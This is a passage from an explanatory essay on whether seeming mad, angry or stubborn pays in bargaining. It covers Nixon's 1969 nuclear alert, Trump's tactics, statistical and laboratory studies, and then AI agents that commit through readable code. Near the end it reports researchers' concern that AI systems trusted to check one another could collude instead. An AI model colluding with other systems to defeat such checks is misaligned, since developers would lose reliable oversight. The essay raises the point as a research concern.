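Nixon replaced the attack with a secret worldwide nuclear alert, which lasted from 13 to 30 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber force, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), called for actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets" but "should not be threatening". Bombers stopped their training flights and stood ready on the ground. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. An American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong and used a small drone to photograph the crew as they noticed it.

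In the last four days, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew in an operation called Giant Lance. Suri describes 18 of them racing towards the Soviet Union, but the order that Burr and Kimball published directs the aircraft to circle over eastern Alaska.

An alert designed to avoid alarming anyone is unlikely to have suggested that the president was out of control. Because the administration also hid it from the American public and allies, Nixon could end it without embarrassment, but he had staked very little on it.

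Nixon's own commanders did not know what the alert was for. On 20 October, a week after it began, Laird's staff gave him a list of questions for a meeting with the Joint Chiefs. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the first was whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese were picking up the tests. After the alert ended, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Laird in a memo that its success was difficult to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

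The alert did create some danger. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, its annual rehearsal for nuclear war, for the same period. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real bombers stand down and ships fall silent. Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judged that Nixon's nuclear alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective. They found that officers fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored others, and carried out others more vigorously than he had intended when that suited their own organisations. Some of what Moscow could observe therefore reflected the habits of American commanders, not the president's state of mind. The risk that most worried the Pentagon,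 a misread exercise message, was probably no more useful as a threat than the hidden Soviet torpedo had been in 1962.

### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

The Soviet navy noticed American ships moving into the Gulf of Aden, and on 21 October some Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course. The CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of "acute concern". Burr and Kimball found no mention of Nixon's nuclear alert in the memoirs of Soviet officials, including Dobrynin's. When the documents came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggested that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed. American officials censored much of the intelligence before releasing it, and the missing material could change this account.

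Moscow understood the spoken threats. On 20 October Dobrynin read Nixon a note from the Soviet leadership, attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In it, the Soviet leaders described the American hints about "alternate" methods as "a rather open threat" to the North Vietnamese and warned that a military solution would be extremely dangerous. They did not mention the alert. Kissinger had hoped that Dobrynin's request for the meeting meant a "big break" on Vietnam, but the note contained nothing new.

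In the American record of his meeting with Dobrynin, at least, Nixon sounds impatient but entirely coherent. He handed Dobrynin a yellow pad, told him to take notes and talked for about half an hour. He said the Soviet Union would be stuck with him for another three years and three months, and that if it would not help end the war, he would find his own way to end it. He added that any measures he took would not be directed against the Soviet Union, and that peace in Vietnam might lead to something dramatic in relations between the two countries. Kissinger told Nixon afterwards that nobody had ever spoken to Dobrynin like that.

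The deadline passed on 1 November without any change in Hanoi's position, and Nixon did not attack. He turned to a slower strategy of withdrawing American troops while building up the South Vietnamese army. The peace agreement of January 1973 allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South. Kissinger said the following year that he had thought it might be "a two-year thing", and Saigon fell in April 1975.

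The episode is good evidence that a president cannot easily frighten an opponent by acting mad in private. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an opponent believes a leader is mad, because the Soviets do not seem to have believed it. Even if they had, the threat might have failed, because North Vietnam had been fighting for years for control of the South and the Soviet Union may not have been able to make it stop.

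### Was the alert about Vietnam?

Historians at the State Department, who had full access to the secret files, could not find a definitive explanation for the alert. They suggested that Nixon may have wanted either to make the Soviets believe he was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or to deter them from attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in March 1969, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Kissinger did not discuss the alert in his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" in response to Soviet threats against China.

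The evidence for Vietnam is more direct. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Wheeler's instructions were to demonstrate that the United States was preparing for "any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969", which was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi. When Suri asked about the alert over lunch, Kissinger said something had to be done to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam. Nixon could have had both purposes in mind.

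If the alert was about China, it looks more successful, since the Soviet Union did not attack and opened border talks with the Chinese on 20 October. But the two countries' premiers had already met in September, so the alert probably had little to do with the talks. In either case, if historians cannot work out what the alert meant even with the American files, the Soviets must have found it hard to interpret without them.

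### "This crazy guy"

Donald Trump has used the idea much more openly. In 2017, according to the news site Axios, he told his trade negotiators to warn South Korea that without immediate concessions "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal". South Korea agreed to a revised deal in 2018. It let each American carmaker sell 50,000 cars a year there under American safety rules, double the previous limit, and let the United States keep a 25 percent tariff on pickup trucks for another twenty years.

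South Korea made concessions after the threat, but it lost little by making them. American carmakers were not close to the old limit, and South Korea was not exporting pickups to the United States. Trump also may not have needed to seem crazy. The agreement allowed either side to leave on 180 days' notice, and a president who thought it a bad deal could rationally have done so.

Trump also claims success with North Korea. He threatened to destroy it in 2017 and met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. McManus notes that in February 2019 Trump recalled that people had called his approach crazy and took credit for bringing North Korea into negotiations. A second summit later that month ended without an agreement, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

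Turkey is a better case for Trump. In 2018 it released Andrew Brunson, an imprisoned American pastor, after Trump imposed sanctions and raised tariffs on Turkish steel. The demand for his release was small and specific, and Turkey knew exactly how to meet it.

In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reviewed this record and earlier cases. They concluded that madman tactics typically fail because the target misses the message, does not believe it, or does not think giving in will make it safe.

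Before his second term, Trump said that China's president would not blockade Taiwan because he knew Trump was crazy. McManus argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2025 that talking about the strategy defeats it, because opponents learn that the madness is an act. A person can be volatile and also boast about it, but the boast gives opponents one more reason to wait and see.

China did wait. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. A week later, with bond markets in turmoil, he suspended most of the increases for 90 days but raised the tariffs on China to 145 percent. China responded with tariffs of 125 percent and restricted its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. In May the two sides agreed to cut the new tariffs, to 30 percent on Chinese goods and 10 percent on American goods. By then investors were using a *Financial Times* columnist's acronym,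 TACO, for "Trump always chickens out". In the reputation models' terms, he had revealed that he was not the obstinate type.

Other governments gave up more. By the end of July, Japan, the European Union and South Korea had accepted 15 percent tariffs on most of their exports and promised large investments in the United States. In June, NATO members had agreed to aim to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related security by 2035, after Trump had repeatedly cast doubt on whether he would protect them. Uncertainty about what he might do probably contributed to these concessions. But all these governments relied on American markets or troops, and the European allies were also worried about the war in Ukraine. China, which could retaliate, conceded much less. A calm president with the same leverage might have got similar results.

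In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, after discussing a framework for Arctic security with the head of NATO. The Europeans took his interest in the Arctic more seriously afterwards, but they had refused his demand, and Denmark kept the island.

In June 2025, when asked whether he would attack Iran's nuclear sites, Trump said that nobody knew what he was going to do. The US bombed them three days later. Keeping Iran uncertain may have helped the attack, but it had not made Iran give up its nuclear programme.

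### Four kinds of perceived madness

Opponents have feared famous madmen for very different reasons. McManus's 2019 typology classifies leaders by whether they seem extreme on one issue or about everything, and by whether opponents expect them to weigh the consequences of their actions, though with extreme preferences, or sometimes to act without weighing them. She chose a case for each of the four combinations and predicted how useful each combination would be.

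| | Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences | Sometimes acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On one issue, or only when provoked** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) |
| **About everything, at any time** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

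Leaders in the bottom row do badly because they offer little assurance. Those in the top left do better than those in the top right because they make the consequences of defiance more certain. An opponent whose critical risk is 50 percent will give way to a fanatic who is sure to attack, but may defy a hothead who would attack only one time in three.

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called him "half mad" in private but reported after meeting him that he had shown "no signs of insanity". The British were struck by how much he cared. Their ambassador in Berlin wrote that Hitler's sense of values was so abnormal that argument seemed powerless, and Chamberlain was certain that a refusal would mean war. Hitler also assured them that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that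 he had no wish to rule people who were not German. McManus thinks Chamberlain probably exaggerated his trust in this promise to win over his colleagues, but he evidently needed the promise to make his case.

A leader loses a reputation for wanting only one thing when he asks for something else. Hitler got the Sudetenland, but six months later he occupied Prague, where most people were not German, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland.

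Khrushchev's opponents thought his goals were much closer to normal. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months before he would sign a treaty ending their military access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Western officials generally believed that he thought war would be very damaging, but they worried about his temper. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was often drunk and "could be expected to commit irrational acts". The British prime minister found him impulsive and sensitive about his dignity, and the British government wanted to offer him concessions. President Eisenhower refused, accepting some risk of war, and Khrushchev withdrew the ultimatum in September 1959.

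Some American officials had also stopped believing that Khrushchev's temper was real. A State Department report of March 1959 argued that his mood swings were strategic. Nixon visited Moscow as vice-president that July and came back convinced that the volatility was an act. Ten years later he tried much the same tactic on Khrushchev's successors.

Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, was at a disadvantage because nobody could imagine him being satisfied. A British intelligence profile from November 2002 called him "a judicious political calculator" who was by no means irrational, but it also described a drive for power and a taste for risk. McManus argues that this view of him helped persuade the Bush administration that he was pursuing weapons of mass destruction and that nothing would deter him from using them. If so, concessions on inspections would probably not have saved him, because the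 administration thought the danger lay in his character. She does not claim that this was the only cause of the 2003 invasion.

The four cases make the typology plausible, but they don't show whether the outcomes depended on the kind of madness or the kind of opponent. The British were inclined to concede to both Hitler and Khrushchev, but Khrushchev failed because he also faced Eisenhower. Saddam and Qaddafi each faced a far stronger country and might have done badly with any reputation. McManus selected well-documented crises from a small pool of leaders, and she presents the comparison as a first test of whether her predictions are plausible.

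### Counting reputations

A larger sample can partly make up for this. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019), published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2021, was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. McManus used press reports to measure how leaders looked to others, rather than their actual mental health. In an early version of the project, described in the LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, she searched news reports from 1986 to 2005 for leaders whom people called crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic. She compared these reputations with the start and outcome of militarised disputes, in which one state uses force against another, threatens it, or displays it, for example by sending a ship.

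The data were later extended to 2010. In Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, McManus reports that the press accused fewer than 8 percent of leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 of insanity, even counting casual remarks, and regularly called fewer than 2 percent madmen.

She tested general deterrence and crisis bargaining separately. General deterrence succeeds when other states do not start a dispute, and a reputation for madness harmed it. That is a serious problem for the theory, which implies that other states should leave a frightening leader alone. In crisis bargaining, which begins once a dispute has started, a reputation for madness was sometimes harmful and, under certain conditions, possibly helpful.

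One would expect such a mixed result if madness has two opposite effects. In the abstract of *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a CEIBS talk, McManus explains that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but makes it harder for him to commit to peace, especially when his reputation for madness is very strong. Economists and political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. A mild reputation for madness might therefore strengthen a leader's threats more than it weakens his promises of peace, while a very strong one would do the reverse.

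Her statistics suggest this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody can directly observe how much a government trusts a promise. Research from 2025 on nonaggression pacts gives it some indirect support. Using McManus's measure, it found that a strong reputation for madness, but not a moderate one, significantly affected whether such pacts were formed. The effect was weaker when the other state was far away or had more allies. This makes sense if frightened neighbours want a written promise, but the leaders may also have wanted the pacts, to escape isolation and look less mad.

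In a corrigendum to the 2019 article, McManus reported that she had miscoded a variable for one side's share of military capabilities. All her main regressions included this variable, so correcting it changed every one of those results, although most of her conclusions still held.

The small number of leaders seen as mad is a bigger problem. In a sample of 1,000 leaders, a rate below 2 percent would mean fewer than twenty whom the press regularly called mad. Each may appear in the data for many years and against many possible opponents, but these repeated observations add limited information because the leader, his army and his enemies are the same. Two or three unusual careers could strongly influence the result.

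Conflict may also create a reputation for madness, since journalists and politicians tend to question a leader's sanity after he has started a fight. Before 2010, the press did not regularly call Vladimir Putin mad. Doubts about his sanity became widespread in 2022, around his invasion of Ukraine, when Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, suggested that he might not be acting rationally. Putin's reputation is strongly connected with his wars, but the invasion did much to create that reputation. A leader's aggression may also both provoke other states and make reporters think he is crazy, even if the reputation itself has no effect.

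Selection makes the crisis results especially hard to interpret. Suppose a leader has 100 possible opponents, of whom 60 would back down in a crisis and 40 never would. If he seems normal, all of them challenge him, and he wins 60 percent of his disputes. If he seems mad, 50 of the 60 who would back down never challenge him, so he has only 50 disputes and wins 10 of them, or 20 percent. His win rate is much lower, but he has got his way with the same 60 opponents, 50 of them without a dispute.

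McManus's finding on general deterrence suggests that this account is incomplete, because it implies that mad leaders do not deter challengers overall. They might still deter timid challengers while attracting others who think an eventual war is inevitable. In her first published summary of the early results, McManus (2017) declined to make a definitive prediction about Trump, but concluded that it is not very common for leaders to benefit greatly from a reputation for madness.

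### Asking people at random

Experiments can avoid selection and reverse causation. In a survey experiment, a researcher describes a situation to many people and randomly varies one detail, such as whether a foreign leader seems mad. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference between the groups beyond chance variation must come from that detail.

Joshua Schwartz ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found more support for the madman theory than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage in bargaining with a foreign adversary. This suggests that leaders with a reputation for madness may have done poorly in the historical data partly because of the circumstances in which they acquired it, rather than because of the reputation itself. The experiments are not strong evidence about real crises, however, because survey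 respondents have no army to mobilise, no intelligence service to tell them that the leader is faking, and no need to deal with the same leader again.

Schwartz also found that a leader who seems mad loses support among his own public. This can reduce his advantage abroad, since a foreign government has less reason to fear him if it expects domestic opposition to stop him. Nixon had this difficulty in 1969, even though most Americans knew nothing of his plans. He told Hanoi he would resort to any means necessary while hundreds of thousands of people were preparing to demonstrate against the Vietnam War.

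## Do anger, stubbornness and erratic moods pay in laboratory bargaining?

Participants in a bargaining experiment have something of their own to lose, though usually not much, unlike people who answer a survey about a mad leader. The experimenter can still decide at random who faces an angry, erratic or stubborn opponent. Many such experiments have found that anger wins concessions, but most of these stop measuring before the other side has had a chance to retaliate.

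### An angry buyer

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) reports three experiments Van Kleef ran with Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. In the first, 128 students in Amsterdam sold a batch of mobile phones to a buyer they could not see, bargaining by computer over the price, warranty and service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the student. Points became tickets in a lottery with a prize of about $40, which only students who reached a deal could enter.

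The buyer was actually a computer program that made the same offers to everyone. Three times during the talks, the student saw a note about the buyer's next offer. The buyer supposedly did not know the student would read these notes. Some included a line such as "this offer makes me really angry", some said the buyer was happy, and some mentioned no feelings.

Students with an angry buyer demanded 490 points on average, compared with 540 when the buyer showed no emotion and 553 when the buyer was happy. Between the first round and the sixth, they lowered their demands by 210 points, compared with 173 for the unemotional buyer and 122 for the happy one. They disliked the angry buyer and felt angrier themselves, but conceded anyway. These figures are demands rather than final deals, because the experimenters broke off the talks after six rounds and left out the ten students who had agreed earlier.

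The second experiment, with 103 students, also varied how much the buyer conceded. When the buyer conceded very little, students lowered their demands by 240 points if it was angry and only 73 if it was happy. When the buyer made large concessions, the figures were 208 and 166, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students also guessed that, when the buyer conceded little, an angry one had a tougher limit than a happy one, and this belief accounted for part of the effect.

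So the students treated anger as evidence of what the buyer would refuse, and they relied on it when the offers left them in doubt. This is close to how reputation works in the formal models, except that a buyer with a tough limit need not be irrational, since he may have a small budget.

Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho (2009) used the ultimatum game to test something closer to Schelling's man with the bloodshot eyes. According to Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry*, most responders chose to report anger to the proposer, and this worked better than claiming to expect a large share. A proposer can ignore a responder's high hopes, but an angry responder might reject the offer out of spite, so proposers made more generous offers.

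### When anger fails

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found in two experiments that people conceded more to an angry negotiator only when they had poor alternatives to a deal. In one experiment, participants read about a negotiator who was or was not angry. In the other, pairs negotiated face to face after the experimenters had advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. The face-to-face experiment also gave evidence that people with poor alternatives conceded more because the angry negotiator seemed tough.

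Suppose that B, in the 100-point game, could earn 30 points by leaving and dealing with somebody else. If A's anger convinces B that A will insist on 80, B will leave because 30 points is better than the 20 on offer, and A will get nothing. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) similarly found, in three experiments with ultimatum games, that anger made a bargainer's limit seem higher, but its effect on the other side's behaviour depended strongly on how the bargaining was structured.

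Too much anger is also less effective than a little. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* describes a study at Rice and Northwestern universities in which moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger, because it seemed tough. Intense anger won less than moderate anger, because people found it inappropriate. McManus's data on leaders may show a similar pattern, though her mad leaders suffer because nobody trusts them to keep the peace, while the furious negotiators seem to have suffered because they gave offence.

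Groups differ in what they find offensive. In experiments that ScienceBlog describes, Asian and Asian American participants made smaller concessions to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the experimenters told them expressing anger was acceptable in the study, they made larger concessions to the angry opponent. European Americans became less willing to concede when they heard that anger was unacceptable. A bargainer who wants to frighten a foreign opponent therefore has to know how that opponent regards anger.

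### Pretending to be angry

In Van Kleef's first two experiments, the students believed they had seen the buyer's private feelings. Most negotiators have to show their anger openly, and the other side may wonder whether it is an act. The third experiment, with 77 students, therefore included both the buyer's private notes and messages the buyer knowingly sent to the student. The table shows the students' average demands, so a lower number is better for the buyer.

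| Buyer's private notes | Buyer sends angry messages | Buyer sends happy messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Angry** | 532 | 465 |
| **Happy** | 522 | 541 |

A privately happy buyer gained very little by sending angry messages, with demands averaging 522 instead of 541. The buyer who did best was privately angry but sent friendly messages. Van Kleef thinks this is because angry messages frightened the students, who then paid less attention to the buyer's real feelings. He also considers a simpler explanation, that people discount anger they know to be a ploy. That would explain why the happy buyer gained so little from angry messages, but not why an angry buyer did better by hiding the anger.

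The friendly buyer with the angry private notes resembles one part of Nixon's plan, in which aides would let slip that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. The students had good reason to trust the notes, because the experimenters had told them that the buyer did not know the students would see them. North Vietnam had no similar assurance that Nixon was unaware of what his aides were saying.

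*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) tested the effects of faking anger. In a face-to-face negotiation, the fakers' opponents raised their demands because they trusted the fakers less. In another experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants watched a video of a potential car buyer and then named a price. They asked the least when the buyer was really angry, more when he was neutral, and the most when he was faking anger. People also had little interest in negotiating with a faker again.

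These results support Frank's argument that anger can make threats credible only if it is hard to fake. They also suggest that Parfit's householder was right to take the drug rather than pretend he had. But they apply only to fakes that people can detect. A perfect imitation would presumably work as well as real anger.

### After the deal

People who reach an agreement often still have to carry it out, which gives the one who conceded a chance for revenge. Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found in *Beyond negotiated outcomes* that negotiators with equal power conceded openly when their opponents got angry, then secretly sabotaged them because they felt mistreated.

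Few experiments could have detected this. In *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom examined 142 studies from an earlier review of anger research. About 85 percent used a computer program or an experimenter's accomplice in place of a real opponent. Only 6 percent paid people directly according to the outcome, and only 20 percent included any interaction after the bargaining. They accept that researchers have replicated the basic finding many times in tasks that mix cooperation with competition, but they doubt that it shows whether anger benefits the person who uses it.

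In their own experiment, real pairs of buyers and sellers of business software bargained for up to $11.50 each in cash, at 1,000 points to the dollar. The experimenters told some buyers to be angry and others to be neutral, and paid them up to $2.50 more if the seller noticed. Each pair then agreed on a contract for producing the software, and the seller decided how much effort to put in, which the buyer never found out. The minimum effort cost the seller 5,000 points and gave a 50 percent chance of good software, while the maximum cost 8,500 and gave an 80 percent chance. Good software was worth 30,000 points to the buyer and bad software 10,000. A seller who chose the minimum therefore saved 3,500 points and cost the buyer 6,000 on average, before any bonus the buyer owed for success.

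Angry buyers did no better than neutral ones in the first negotiation. They averaged 37 points less, a difference worth about 4 cents that could easily be due to chance. Expressing anger generally reduced the seller's trust and effort, and angry buyers ended up with less in total.

The experiment had only 66 pairs, and some of the buyers were poor actors. Of the 37 whom sellers rated for anger, 11 seemed so calm that they earned none of the extra payment. Convincing anger might still have gained buyers something during the talks. The evidence of later harm is stronger, because other experiments found similar effects. Across four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, Campagna and colleagues (2016) found that feigned anger brought little benefit during the talks and did lasting damage afterwards, which they called "blowback". Bottom also worked on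 that paper, so its support is not fully independent, but Wang and colleagues separately found covert retaliation.

Angry negotiators may also change their own behaviour. Across five studies in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom found that people who had used anger as a tactic felt guiltier and thought their counterparts trusted them less. The three studies in *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* likewise link fake anger to guilt and a worse experience of the negotiation. Jang and Bottom found that people generally consider the tactic unethical and are unwilling to use it. The tactic may work partly because this reluctance makes it rare, so opponents take anger at face value.

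Low stakes can make anger look more or less effective in these experiments than it would be in larger negotiations. A student may give up a few lottery tickets to placate an unpleasant stranger, while a company would tolerate the anger to save a million dollars. But a student also loses little if the talks collapse, and so may defy an angry opponent when a company that needed the deal might concede. The experiments show reliably that people read anger as a sign of firmness, but they are much weaker evidence of how large a concession it would win in a merger or a nuclear crisis.

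### Erratic moods

In 2013 Marwan Sinaceur and three colleagues published experiments on negotiators whose moods kept changing. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge that people who alternated between anger and another emotion were more likely to win concessions than those who were consistently angry, and that this held across three different research methods. Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* explains that people facing an unpredictable opponent felt they lacked control and backed down.

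This result can be reconciled with Schelling's view that it is usually a mistake for a leader simply to be hard to read, because a moody negotiator in a laboratory can hurt the other person only by refusing a deal. Once they agree, the danger is over, so the chance of disaster after compliance (*r* in the earlier table of threateners) is zero. The "wild regardless" threatener failed because the target expected to suffer even if it complied, a possibility these experiments leave out. They are good evidence that erratic people alarm others into conceding, but not that a government would give way to a leader who might attack it anyway.

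A person who is sometimes cheerful may also seem easier to satisfy than one who is always furious, so the good moods may have offered some reassurance alongside the threat from the bad ones. The researchers favour the explanation about control, but both could be true.

Rice Business adds that longer negotiations may call for a more measured approach, and that mood swings probably won't impress someone who already has an attractive offer elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a calm person would benefit from faking mood swings. People penalise anger when they can tell it is fake, and they might penalise a faked change of mood too.

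### Copying a stubborn computer

Stubbornness is easier to test than anger because experimenters can program a perfectly stubborn player and tell everyone it is there. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's theory that rational bargainers imitate obstinate ones this way. Two players each made a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each player had to keep choosing whether to insist or give in. Some players were programs that never gave in. People copied the programs' demands, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often than predicted and their disputes lasted longer.

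*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested whether having an alternative to agreement would stop people from imitating stubborn bargainers. The 392 participants were students in Norway and Denmark, who earned between 24 and 32 euros on average. Players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10 percent after each round. In some sessions, every player knew there was a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that demanded 70 percent and never accepted less.

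When the only alternative to agreement was more delay, 45 percent of people opened by demanding exactly 70 percent of the pie. In other sessions, either player could walk out, leaving each with a third, and the share demanding 70 percent fell to 13 percent. The theory predicts this fall because a responder who thinks she is facing a robot that insists on 70 percent would rather leave with 33 percent than accept 30, so a person who imitates the robot only drives her away. When two people bargained with each other, the average delay also fell, from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

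The option to leave did not significantly reduce how much value players lost. Some responders walked out even when the offer was worth more than a third of the pie, apparently because they thought it unfair. Each exit destroyed a third of the pie. In the sessions with both robots and exits, pairs of people lost 11 percent of the pie on average, but only 2 percent when they reached an agreement. The theory allowed for stubborn people and sensible ones who imitate them, but not for people who would accept less to avoid being treated unfairly.

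Robots also made the human players collectively poorer. In games between two people with no exit, the players lost about 6 percentage points more of the pie in sessions that included robots than in sessions that didn't. This agrees with Abreu and Gul's theory, in which a reputation for obstinacy helps only the player whose reputation is stronger. Here all players were equally likely to be robots, so imitating a robot mostly wasted time.

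In the sessions without robots, about one person in ten demanded more than two-thirds of the pie, whether or not players could walk out. These people kept doing so in later games, although opponents routinely turned them down, and Heggedal and colleagues take them to be naturally obstinate. In theory, others should have imitated them when players could not walk out, but there was no sign that they did. The researchers suggest that people imitate stubbornness only when everyone has the same idea of what a stubborn person demands. In the other sessions, the robots gave players that shared idea. Outside a laboratory, bargainers aren't told how many people are stubborn or what those people demand.

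People also differ in how readily they pretend to be stubborn. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran another experiment based on Abreu and Gul's model. Men were more likely than women to imitate the stubborn types when players did not know each other's gender, but not when they knew it. Pairs of men took longer than other pairs to agree.

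Fear of embarrassment seems to have had little effect on whether players imitated robots. In further sessions, Heggedal and colleagues told players after each game whether their opponent had been a robot or a person, which exposed anyone who had bluffed. The share of people demanding 70 percent changed by less than one percentage point. But players remained anonymous, so someone caught imitating a robot could do it again to the next opponent.

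## Do AI agents have stronger means and motives to bind or disguise themselves?

In the experiment with stubborn robots, a few lines of code made the robots refuse anything below 70 percent, and the experimenters told the players so. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, could be just as stubborn. Its owner could prove this to the other side by showing them its code, letting them test a copy, or locking its instructions until the talks are over, while a person who swears he will never give in can offer no such proof.

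Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish commitments to a fixed action from commitments that depend on what others do. A party can often make the first kind alone, by taking a step that is hard to reverse. The second kind is more powerful but harder to arrange, because the party has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour, like the responder in the ultimatum game. Software can help, for example through a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, without a court to enforce it. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could pay the third party $200 to cancel the buyer's bet. If a smart contract held the $5,000 and would destroy it as soon as the price passed $16,000, there would be no third party for the seller to pay.

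### Programs that read each other

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to a 1956 article by Schelling. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized it as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play on his behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

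The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's solution, a program called CliqueBot that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect.

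The same trick works in the 100-point game. Suppose both players submit a program that is flexible towards an exact copy of itself and firm towards any other program. Each gets 50 points. A player who submits a different program will face a firm opponent and get at most 20, so the even split is stable.

But so are many other splits. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as he could secure against a hostile opponent. In the 100-point game that minimum is 20, so a program that always demands 80 can be in equilibrium with one that gives way. Conditional programs can hold players to a division but don't determine which one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on such programs has focused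 on equilibria rather than on what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. If one player submits the copy-matching program and the other submits "always firm", both get nothing.

CliqueBot is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if two people write slightly different versions of it, the programs will defect against each other. One remedy is a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Duclaux and colleagues cite a proof by Andrew Critch and others that two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though the reasoning seems circular, since each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

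Another remedy is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Since the opponent may be running a simulation too, each program needs a small chance of cooperating without running one, or the chain of simulations would never end. If that chance is 5 percent, the chain averages 20 links. In the 100-point game, where being flexible takes the place of cooperating, a rival who always insists on 80 would get it only 5 percent of the time, for an average of 4 points. But the copying program's owner would average only 1 point against this rival, while giving in would have earned 20. The program protects its owner only if the rival reads it before making an irreversible choice.

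Today's AI systems are harder to read than these short programs because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a list of rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of code. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about each other and found that more transparency led to more cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments. They consider this a possible danger because developers may rely on AI systems to check one another, and the systems could collude instead.

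A bargainer may also lie about its code. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other party might supply fake code or change its program after sharing it. Katz found the same weakness in managers' contracts.

### Would an automatic threat be easier to believe?

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with a Cold War system called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to decide whether to launch.

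In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a threat is more credible without that last human decision. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a more explicit warning that Russia would respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin would order the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows the effect of automation compared with an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

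| Participants | Estimated chance of a nuclear strike if NATO defies the threat | Support for defying it | Estimated chance of a mistaken strike if NATO complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

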